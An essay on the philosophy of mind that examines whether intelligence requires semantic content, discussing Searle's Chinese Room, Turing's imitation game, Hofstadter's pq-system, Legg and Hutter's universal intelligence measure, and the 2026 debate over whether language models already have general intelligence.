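# Does intelligence require semantic content? The disputed premise in the debate over machine intelligence

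## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Many philosophical arguments against machine intelligence share the premise that anything intelligent must have inner states that mean something. When someone works out that the chemist's has closed, for example, their thought is about the chemist's and can be right or wrong. On this view, a computer only rearranges marks according to rules, and those marks have meaning only for the computer's users. Most AI researchers do without the premise because they define intelligence by what a system achieves over a range of tasks. A philosopher and an engineer can therefore agree on everything a program did to solve a problem and still disagree about whether it was intelligent.

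The argument has three lines. In them, "semantic content" means what a thought or symbol is about, which makes it capable of being true or false.

1. Whatever is intelligent has states with semantic content of its own (the first premise).
2. Running a program does not by itself give a system states with semantic content of its own (the second premise).
3. So running a program does not by itself make a system intelligent.

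The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For any program, the second premise implies that something could run it and have no content of its own, and the first premise implies that this thing would not be intelligent. Running a program is therefore not enough for intelligence, however large the program is, which is why people who accept the premises see no need to wait for the next generation of software.

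The American philosopher John Searle published a closely related argument in 1984. According to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that programs are purely formal, that human minds have mental contents, and that form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it. He concluded that programs by themselves do not suffice for minds. Searle supported the claim about form with his Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a program, without understanding any Chinese. Together, the claims about programs and form yield the second premise above.

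Few people would dispute his remaining line, that human minds have contents. The first premise goes much further. Humans are intelligent and have contentful thoughts, but it does not follow that whatever is intelligent has them, just as the fact that birds fly and have feathers does not show that whatever flies has feathers. The first premise needs its own support, and in much of the debate it gets none. For example, in a teaching dialogue from the University at Buffalo, a character named Con objects that AI programs only manipulate symbols, whereas cognition involves interpreting them. Pro, who defends AI, is "not so sure about that" but accepts it for the sake of argument, and Con moves straight on to whether symbol manipulation could ever amount to interpretation.

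### From programs to actual machines

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound because it includes the words "by itself". Owning a piano does not by itself make someone a pianist, but an owner who has also practised may be one. A machine that runs a program also has other properties. It is made of particular materials, and it may have cameras, microphones and motors. If it runs a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text), the model's settings come from long exposure to human writing. The stronger conclusion, that no actual machine is intelligent, requires the further claim that nothing else about actual machines gives them content of their own.

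Searle argued against the view that formal computation on symbols can produce thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He accepted that some machines can think, because he counted brains as machines.

The same entry reports a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers that targets the gap between a program and a running machine. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This argument fails, apparently because it treats the recipe on the page and the baking in the oven as one thing. "Running a program" is open to the same confusion. The second premise is easy to believe if the phrase means only that certain marks follow one another in a certain order. It is a much stronger claim if the phrase means everything that the electronic process does, and its defenders then need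 an argument about physical processes as well as one about marks.

The further claim about actual machines depends partly on facts about each one. A pocket calculator, a warehouse robot and a language model connect with the world in very different ways, and thinking about programs in general will not show whether any of those connections is enough for semantic content.

### Syntax, content and aboutness

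*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. A library clerk who knows no Finnish can file Finnish books in alphabetical order, because the order depends only on the letters.

The *semantic content* of a symbol or state is what it means or is about. Content is what allows it to be true or false, accurate or mistaken. A note that reads "the plumber comes on Tuesday" has content because it is about the plumber and is false if she comes on Wednesday. The paper's weight and colour are not semantic content, because they cannot be mistaken.

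*Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for being about something, or "aboutness", as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) gloss it in *Intentionality*. They observe that a belief can be about icebergs, though icebergs themselves are not about anything. The word misleads newcomers because it has no special connection to intending. Intending to do something is an intentional state, but so are remembering, regretting and wanting something. *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to medieval philosophy and credits Franz Brentano with reviving it in the nineteenth century. Brentano treated aboutness as what distinguishes the mental from everything else.

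Some things that are plainly not minds also seem to be about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions pictures, signposts and words, and gives the usual explanation that their aboutness comes from the minds that produce them. They have *derived content*, which a thing has only because someone interprets it or uses it in a certain way. A knot in a handkerchief can be about a dentist's appointment, but only because its owner decided that it should be. Her memory of the appointment has what philosophers call *original content*, because it is about the appointment whether or not anyone interprets it.

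Both premises therefore include the phrase "of its own". Nobody denies that the figures in a bank's computer are about money, or that a chess program's output describes chess moves. The argument over machine intelligence concerns content that would remain if the programmers and users went away. According to Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Searle*, a summary of his case, a chess computer is probably too simple to have any original intentionality and has at most a derivative kind, which depends on its programmers. Some philosophers reject the contrast between original and derived content. Daniel Dennett holds that all content is derived, in people as well as in machines, because talk of what a system believes or wants is a tool for predicting what it will do. If he is right, the premises as they stand require a kind of content that nothing has.

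### Four words that run together

We should not assume at the outset that intelligence, understanding, reasoning and consciousness are the same thing. The dispute is partly about what intelligence is, but everyone connects it with solving problems and coping with new situations. Understanding is grasping what something means. Reasoning is moving from some claims to others because the first support the second, and each step is an inference. Being conscious is having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee.

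It is easy to describe cases in which one of these seems to be present without another. In 1948 Alan Turing described a chess program, written in plain language, that a person could carry out by hand. The person would need to know nothing about chess, and a move such as "N–QB7" could be a meaningless string to him, but the moves might still be good. Whether they win games is a separate question from whether the person, or the person and the instructions together, understands chess. Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that works out its situation too late is not intelligent in practice. But a very slow creature might still understand each thing it hears perfectly well. And a robot could perhaps have a dog's level of consciousness, with desires and beliefs, but understand no human language.

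Writers often slip from one of these terms to another. In 1950 Turing proposed his conversation test as a test of intelligence. Searle's 1980 reply was mainly about understanding. By 2010 he was describing what he had shown in terms of consciousness and intentionality, a shift that the original argument does not directly support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Searle made the shift because he thought that a state with original content must at least be capable of becoming conscious, but many people who accept the rest of his case need not accept this. Showing that no computer feels anything would therefore not be enough to show that no computer is intelligent. One would also need to show that content requires consciousness and that intelligence requires content.

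### A symbol system with two readings

A toy system that Douglas Hofstadter invented for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* makes the relation between form and content easier to see. Notes on the book from Loyola Marymount University summarize the system's rules. It has three symbols: `p`, `q` and the hyphen. Its starting strings, called axioms, each consist of any number of hyphens, then `p-q`, then the same number of hyphens plus one more. A single rule makes new strings from old ones by adding one hyphen to the group between `p` and `q` and one to the group at the end. Logicians call every string obtained this way a theorem, including the axioms.

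Deriving the string `--p---q-----` takes an axiom and two uses of the rule. The table gives two ways of reading each line. In both, a group of hyphens stands for the number of hyphens in it. For addition, `p` means "plus" and `q` means "equals". For subtraction, `p` means "equals" and `q` means "taken from".

| String | How it arises | Read as addition | Read as subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--p-q---` | axiom | 2 plus 1 equals 3 | 2 equals 1 taken from 3 |
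| `--p--q----` | rule, applied once | 2 plus 2 equals 4 | 2 equals 2 taken from 4 |
| `--p---q-----` | rule, applied again | 2 plus 3 equals 5 | 2 equals 3 taken from 5 |

All six readings in the table are true, as they would be for any other theorems. An interpretation assigns a meaning to each symbol, and a rule *preserves truth* under an interpretation if it never leads from a true string to a false one. Suppose a string with *x*, *y* and *z* hyphens in its three groups is true as addition, so that *x* + *y* = *z*. The rule turns it into a string that reads *x* + (*y* + 1) = *z* + 1, which is also true because it adds one to each side. The axioms all read *x* + 1 = *x* + 1, which is true for any *x*. Since the axioms are true and the rule preserves truth, every theorem is true. The same argument works for subtraction, where an axiom reads *x* = (*x* + 1) − 1 and the rule leads from *x*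 = *z* − *y* to *x* = (*z* + 1) − (*y* + 1).

The proof is about what the strings mean, but a device can follow the rule without using their meaning. If it adds hyphens in the right places, it will produce only correct sums, and it can test strings as well as make them. Caviness (2011) describes the test in *pq-System Explorer*, an interactive version of the system. The device undoes the rule step by step until the string either is an axiom or has lost its proper shape. The result depends only on form, even where a human reader would like to go by meaning. The string `--p--p-q-----` can be read as 2 plus 2 plus 1 equals 5, but it is not a theorem, because no axiom has two `p`s and the rule never adds one.

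Truth also depends on the fit between rules and reading, as a variant of Hofstadter's shows. Further notes from Loyola Marymount University work through it. The variant adds a second kind of axiom, in which the last group has exactly as many hyphens as the first. This makes `--p-q--` a theorem, but read as addition it means that 2 plus 1 equals 2, which is false. The rule then leads to `--p--q---`, or 2 plus 2 equals 3. The rule is as sound as before, but it can now start from false strings. If `q` is read as "is greater than or equal to" instead, every theorem is true again, with no change to the strings.

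People can disagree about what the example shows about content. Someone who accepts the second premise will point out that nothing in the rules favours addition over subtraction. The device does exactly the same thing whichever operation the reader has in mind, so, on this view, the meaning must come from the reader. Searle held that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". Hofstadter concluded instead that meaning arises when someone perceives that the structure of the strings matches the structure of something else, and that once the match is there, the symbols almost inevitably take on meaning.

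The example does not settle which of the two readings is right. They are closer than they look, since 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 = 5 − 3 hold in exactly the same cases. They give `p` and `q` different meanings but agree on which strings are true. The hyphens could also count either sheep or minutes. But the system is tiny and has no connection with anything outside it, so it would be rash to infer that the symbols of a vast system with cameras attached would be equally open to different readings.

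The example also helps those who doubt the first premise. It shows that rules that ignore meaning can reliably produce truths, even in arithmetic, which people once thought required a mind. No one would call the hyphen device intelligent, but its success raises the question of how much else such rules can get right.

### Possible responses

Anyone who accepts both premises must also accept that no program is sufficient for intelligence, however capable the system running it is. If they also accept the claim about actual machines, they must conclude that nothing anyone has built so far is intelligent.

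Those who deny the first premise don't need to settle whether computers have semantic content, and may even grant that computers have none of their own. They hold that intelligence is a matter of what a system manages to do, or how it does it, and that neither requires the system's states to mean anything.

Others deny the second premise. The functionalist in the Southern Illinois University Edwardsville summary, who thinks mental states are defined by the job they do, holds that running a sophisticated enough program would by itself give a computer original intentional states. This view is easily confused with the view that a computer's states get their content from cameras, motors or a history of learning. Someone who holds the latter can accept the second premise and the conclusion that a program alone is not enough, and reject only the further claim about actual machines.

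The question may also have no single answer. People may use "intelligent" in more than one sense, and the first premise may be true in one sense and false in another. The philosopher and the engineer who watched the same program could then both be right, and they would have to decide which sense matters for their purpose.

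## Why AI research treats machine intelligence as uncontroversial

Most AI researchers never take a position on the first premise, that intelligence requires semantic content. Their reasons vary, and only some conflict with the premise. Someone who builds a machine to diagnose illnesses, or forecasts how such machines will affect hospitals, can accept that the machine's states mean nothing to it and carry on working. But a researcher who defines intelligence as success at tasks has to reject it.

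### Turing's change of question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Because the players type, the machine is not at a disadvantage for lacking a face or voice.

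Turing did not offer the imitation game as a definition of thinking. A machine could lose the game while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing conceded that this objection was "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine plays well. The paper also has less to do with intelligence than its title suggests. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing hardly used the word after the title, in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

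One objection Turing discussed comes close to the first premise. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, read strictly, this standard would leave each of us unsure whether anyone else thinks, since nobody can be another person and check. In practice, he said, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already play a version of his game when they hold oral examinations to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a winter's day" would do as well, and the writer answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

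The example suggests that Turing did not simply dismiss understanding. An oral examination tests for understanding, and he seems to have thought that a machine that did well in one would give us the same evidence of it as a student does. If so, he did not need to deny that intelligence requires contentful states. But we can judge students by an examination partly because we already know what students are like, and a machine built to give plausible answers might do well for some other reason.

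Turing wrote little about meaning itself, but what he wrote is consistent with the view that a machine's content derives from the people who use it. He said a machine can draw a false conclusion only "when some meaning is attached to the output signals". He also said that we might call an equation the "subject matter" of a machine solving it, and that this phrase means something, "at least to the people who deal with it", but he did not ask whether it could mean anything to the machine.

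Turing also made two forecasts. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The first forecast came true, though late. Johnson reports in a University of California news article that researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The second forecast has not come true, because the claim that machines think is still disputed.

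### Building machines that do the job

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) treated artificial intelligence as a programme of work. They asked for ten men and two months to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it", and they did not define intelligence.

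People who accept the first premise can agree that a machine might simulate every feature of intelligence without having any, just as a flight simulator can reproduce every feature of a flight to Lisbon without taking anyone there. But McCarthy and his colleagues also speculated, more boldly, that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. On this view, forming a general idea means admitting a new word, together with rules about which sentences containing it follow from others. Someone acquires the word "widow", for example, by learning to infer "she was married" from "she is a widow". The account doesn't connect the word with any actual widow. If much of our thinking works like that, then either content matters less to human intelligence than many philosophers suppose, or having content largely consists of following such rules. McCarthy and his colleagues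 admitted that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples.

McCarthy later defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Such definitions fit the attitude that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009). They reported that most AI researchers take it for granted that machines can act intelligently, and do not care whether a machine that does so really thinks. Russell and Norvig also had little interest in imitation, pointing out that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons.

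Russell and Norvig were describing their colleagues and did not claim to have polled them. Even if the description is accurate, it gives us no reason to reject the first premise. A bridge engineer may not care whether numbers exist, but we would not treat that as evidence either way.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Some researchers have gone further and argued that intelligence consists in achievement. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for common features that could apply to any system. One definition, from 1921, described intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter asked whether a library would then be intelligent. They noted that, on modern accounts, information counts as knowledge only in a context that gives it meaning, but they found this hard to define.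 Instead, they required that an agent be able to use its knowledge. Their own definition reads, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To make this exact, they have an agent and an environment take turns sending signals. The environment sends an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning both coins whenever it is right. If the coins are fair, its best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will learn this from the results and change its guesses, without needing any idea of what a coin is. The environment sends a reward because a tester cannot assume that the agent understands instructions, and so has to train it much as people train dogs.

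The measure itself is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

and its symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is just a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of signals.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
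- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) (capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. Agent A does well in the simplest environment and badly in the most complex. Agent B does moderately well in the simplest and perfectly in the other two.

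| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's reward × weight | B's reward | B's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 1.0 | 0.0313 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0.0039 |
| Total | | | 0.129 | | 0.110 |

A ranks as more intelligent because of the weighting, whereas a plain average of the rewards would give A 0.5 and B about 0.87. A would rank higher even if it earned nothing in the second and third environments, because its 0.1125 from the first is already more than B's total.

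Legg and Hutter defend the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but the people who set the test would mark that wrong. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore do well on average, and the weighting gives it a higher score for doing so. Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. So even for Legg and Hutter, intelligence means doing what one could expect to succeed, whether or not it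 succeeds on a given occasion.

Others who work with the measure have doubts about the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places the informal definition among many that relate intelligence to performance in decisions, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Leike and Hutter emphasize in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of reference computer also matters. If, on a different reference computer, each of our three environments took five bits to describe, A would score about 0.047 and B about 0.081, which reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter had argued that such changes in description length are small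 for reasonable choices of computer, but a small change of two or three bits is enough here. Any practical test also has to approximate the measure, because nobody can compute K exactly.

None of these disputes is about semantic content, and no term in the formula represents it. The formal version doesn't require the agent to have intentional states such as wanting something, although the informal definition uses the word "goal". The goal is part of the environment, which supplies the rewards, and the agent could be anything that turns signals into actions. Legg and Hutter, who call their approach "unabashedly functional", include among their examples a person pressing buttons and a program that prints the digits of a number.

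This is deliberate, as their reply to Searle shows. They say that if understanding measurably affects performance, the measure already accounts for it, and that otherwise it is of no practical concern and they are not even sure how to define it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a lack of understanding to show up as failure. It will not persuade someone who holds the first premise for other reasons, because he never claimed that content affects the score.

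Legg and Hutter built on psychologists' definitions of intelligence, but those definitions give little support to the view that intelligence does not require semantic content. The people whom psychologists test all have thoughts about things, so psychologists have no reason to include this in a definition. The definitions may omit semantic content because intelligence does not need it, or because nobody thought to mention it.

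### Consequences without minds

Writers interested in what powerful machines might do pass over the first premise for a different reason. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He left open how it would work and whether it would be conscious, because his subject was how it might come about and what would follow.

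David Chalmers made the reasoning explicit in 2010 in *The Singularity*, which begins with an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than we can, and those could design better ones still. Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect copy of a brain's workings on a computer might lack intelligence or a mind. Chalmers answered that, for this argument, we can stipulate that "intelligence" refers to behaviour. In his view, the conclusion that machines will far outdo us in that sense would still matter enormously.

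Chalmers's stipulation is hard to object to, since Good's argument requires the machines to produce better designs but not to know what those designs are about. But the stipulation does not affect the first premise, and anyone who accepts both premises can adopt it for the length of a discussion. It is also suited only to some questions. For example, we may not be able to tell from a machine's behaviour alone whether it can be wronged, since that is a question about its place in the world.

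### The claim that language models are already intelligent

The writers so far were mostly discussing machines that did not exist yet. When language models arrived, some people began to say that general intelligence had been reached. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. The version that drew the most criticism from philosophers was *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. In it, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist answered that it does.

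They began with a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They asked for both breadth, or ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those areas. A pocket calculator is better at sums than any human but fails for lack of breadth. As Johnson reports, they also said that a generally intelligent system need not be free of error, cover every field, work as a human brain does, or exceed human abilities. No individual human is perfect or masters everything, and they thought it unfair to ask more of a machine.

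They then sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier, the level of Turing's test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They thought the leading language models had reached the first two tiers. They argued that this was enough to credit the models with general intelligence, because we credit ordinary people with it on much weaker evidence.

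Philosophers call the step from the evidence to the conclusion an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a certain rash and a fever infers measles because measles would explain them better than anything else she can think of. In the same way, Chen and his colleagues wrote, we recognise understanding in other people without looking inside their heads. We "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", as Daily Nous quotes them, and no single test is decisive.

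This fits a little awkwardly with their definition. If general intelligence is just the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, then a system that does them has it, and the only thing left to infer is that it will keep doing them. If general intelligence is something that lies behind the performance and explains it, then performance is only evidence of it, which other evidence might outweigh. They have to reject the first premise only on the first reading. On the second, a defender of the premise could accept their whole method and say that what we infer in other people includes contentful thoughts.

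Some of the objections they answered come close to the premise that intelligence requires semantic content. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Success at difficult new problems would refute the prediction of failure, but the models could still lack understanding. The hyphen device in Hofstadter's system, for example, correctly derives sums that nobody has written down, and no one thinks it understands them.

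Another objection is that the models have a model only of words, not of the world. Chen and his colleagues replied that a world model requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". A system that can say what would happen to a glass if it fell off a table has, to that extent, a model of glasses and tables. In the comments at Daily Nous, Ali Hasan points out that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room, and that Chen and his colleagues don't address the conflict. He seems to be right. If the man in the room has good enough instructions, he can answer questions in Chinese about falling glasses without knowing that they are about glasses. The ability to answer may well be enough for a world model in some useful sense, but the dispute is over whether it is enough for content, and Chen and his colleagues needed to argue that it is.

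They answered the complaint that the models have no bodies by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But Hawking had a body and had spent years seeing and moving among the things he wrote about. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that words can be about anything for a system that has never had any other contact with the world. The alien is a better example for their purpose, but we naturally imagine it with a planet and a life of its own. Daniel Story, another commenter, also noticed that the writers define the standard by the tasks humans can do, then accuse critics of bias towards humans when they include tasks that involve moving.

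Others objected to the comment as a whole. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that the writers slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two phrases meant the same thing. The philosopher Edward Feser attacked the comment by disputing the first premise.

### Are people and language models comparable?

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a short reply in *Nature* itself, objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes that we can compare by their outputs. We attribute intelligence to people without having another explanation for their behaviour, because we do not fully understand how human minds produce it. But engineers built language models by optimizing the statistical prediction of tokens, and Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do without any appeal to understanding or intelligence. On this view, establishing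 that a machine was intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

He is right that the comparison is uneven. An inference to the best explanation has to take in everything we know, including where the thing came from. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, develops the point in a comment under the Daily Nous article, using the example of fruit in a grocer's shop. We can tell at a glance that the fruit was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* makes a harsher version of this complaint, that the AI industry uses language to forge the evidence of thought. Developers train language models on human writing, so we should expect some resemblance to human conversation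 whether or not the models think. A conversation with a model is therefore weaker evidence of thought than the same conversation with a stranger on a train.

But Vannacci's explanation is less complete than he suggests. "Predicting the next token" describes the task engineers trained the model on, but not how the model gets from a particular geometry problem to a correct proof. Similarly, natural selection produced the human brain, but "it helped our ancestors to reproduce" doesn't fully explain how someone found a proof. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says in Johnson's article that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose.

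Vannacci's standard is also too strict. If a machine's behaviour has physical causes, a complete description of its mechanism will account for that behaviour, however intelligent the machine is. The same presumably holds for us. If neuroscientists one day fully explained how brains produce speech, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could reply that the standard does not apply to people because we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case. That is reasonable, but it makes a machine's intelligence depend on whether the machine is like us in the right respects, rather than on whether its mechanism explains its behaviour.

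Maudlin takes this more defensible line. He holds that we call others intelligent when we have good reason to think that they do something "appropriately similar to what we do", and that matching outputs are not enough, since a gigantic table of ready-made answers could in principle produce them. He would more readily call a silicon-based alien intelligent than a computer built by a large team of engineers, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. He does not say which similarities matter, and he admits that we do not know how our own intelligence works. Having states with content might matter, but so might learning or a certain way of working through a problem, and a machine could do either of these even if its states meant nothing to it.

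### How far the agreement goes

Machine intelligence is uncontroversial in one sense, since there is wide agreement that some machine could in principle be intelligent. Vannacci allows that artificial general intelligence may be possible, and Maudlin allows that silicon aliens could be intelligent. Even Searle could agree, since his objection concerned programs rather than machines.

There is much less agreement about current systems. In a *Nature* comment, Chen and his colleagues argue that language models already have general intelligence, but philosophers and others immediately disagreed. Some of the disagreement is about evidence and some is about definitions, and higher scores on harder tests would not answer the objections.

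In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for the field, asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. Scaling up means using broadly the same methods with larger models, more data and more computing power. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought this approach unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. A researcher can think that one approach will fall short while being certain that another will succeed, so the figure doesn't show that experts doubt machine intelligence, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. The question also didn't cover whether intelligence requires semantic content. The answers date from before the *Nature* comment and need not contradict it, since the respondents may have had something more demanding in mind than the ability to do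 most of what an individual person can do.

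## The case that intelligence requires semantic content

John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. Because the argument is about understanding, someone who accepts it still needs a reason to conclude that the machine is not intelligent. Edward Feser, John Haugeland and Luciano Floridi have each connected intelligence with meaning or understanding, though for different reasons.

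### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to claims about software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, a reader will say no, although this is not stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that the computer literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories. Searle called the view behind these claims, that a computer with the right program really has a mind, "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying minds.

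To test strong AI, Searle imagined himself doing what the computer does.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. To him it is just squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. A third batch arrives, with more rules in English that tell him which shapes to hand back.
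4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's.
6. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

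The English stories provide the comparison Searle needs. His answers in English and Chinese look equally good from outside, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, while in Chinese he knows only which shapes go with which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore, strong AI is false. One counterexample is enough because the claim is about anything that runs the program. Searle thought better programs would not help, because a person could follow any rules without understanding what the symbols mean.

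Critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, and said he understood French less well than English, and German less well still. But he thought the computer's understanding was zero, like an adding machine's.

Other critics doubt that we can trust our reaction to such a strange case. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker added that the magnet does make waves, but they are much too slow for us to see. Perhaps a man shuffling paper is likewise too slow for us to recognise what he does as understanding. The comparison shows that our reaction could be wrong. But physicists have a theory that explains what slow waves and light have in common, and we have no comparable theory of understanding that would show the reaction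 is wrong here.

### Does anything else in the room understand Chinese?

Many critics accept that the man does not understand Chinese but deny that this settles the matter. According to the *systems reply*, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, scratch paper and stacks of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Churchlands argue similarly that your whole brain understands English even though no neuron in it does.

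Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle concluded that the system could not understand Chinese either, "because the system is just a part of him".

The last step is doubtful, because a part of someone can do things that the person cannot. Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Few people could solve a tensor equation on paper. So the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that nothing in him understands it.

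Searle anticipated a version of this objection, in which the man has two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". In his view, the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it gave the right answers, and he meant the thought experiment to show that right answers are not enough. He added that we can also describe digestion as information processing, though nobody wants to say that the stomach understands anything.

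A related reply is that the process understands Chinese, rather than the man or the room. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy called the man who has memorised the rules Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. He agreed that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but thought that Jekyll does if certain other conditions are met. Philosophers have since developed this idea into the *virtual-mind reply*, according to which a running program may create a new mind distinct from whoever or whatever runs it. Similarly, one video game console can produce a clever character who speaks Chinese and a dim one who speaks only English, and neither character is the console.

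The philosopher David Cole supports the reply by imagining questions that someone outside the room might ask in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height, describe his breakfast, or express his beliefs or memories, so if anyone is answering for themselves, it is not Searle. A suitable program could also answer questions in Korean, giving a different life story and denying any knowledge of Chinese.

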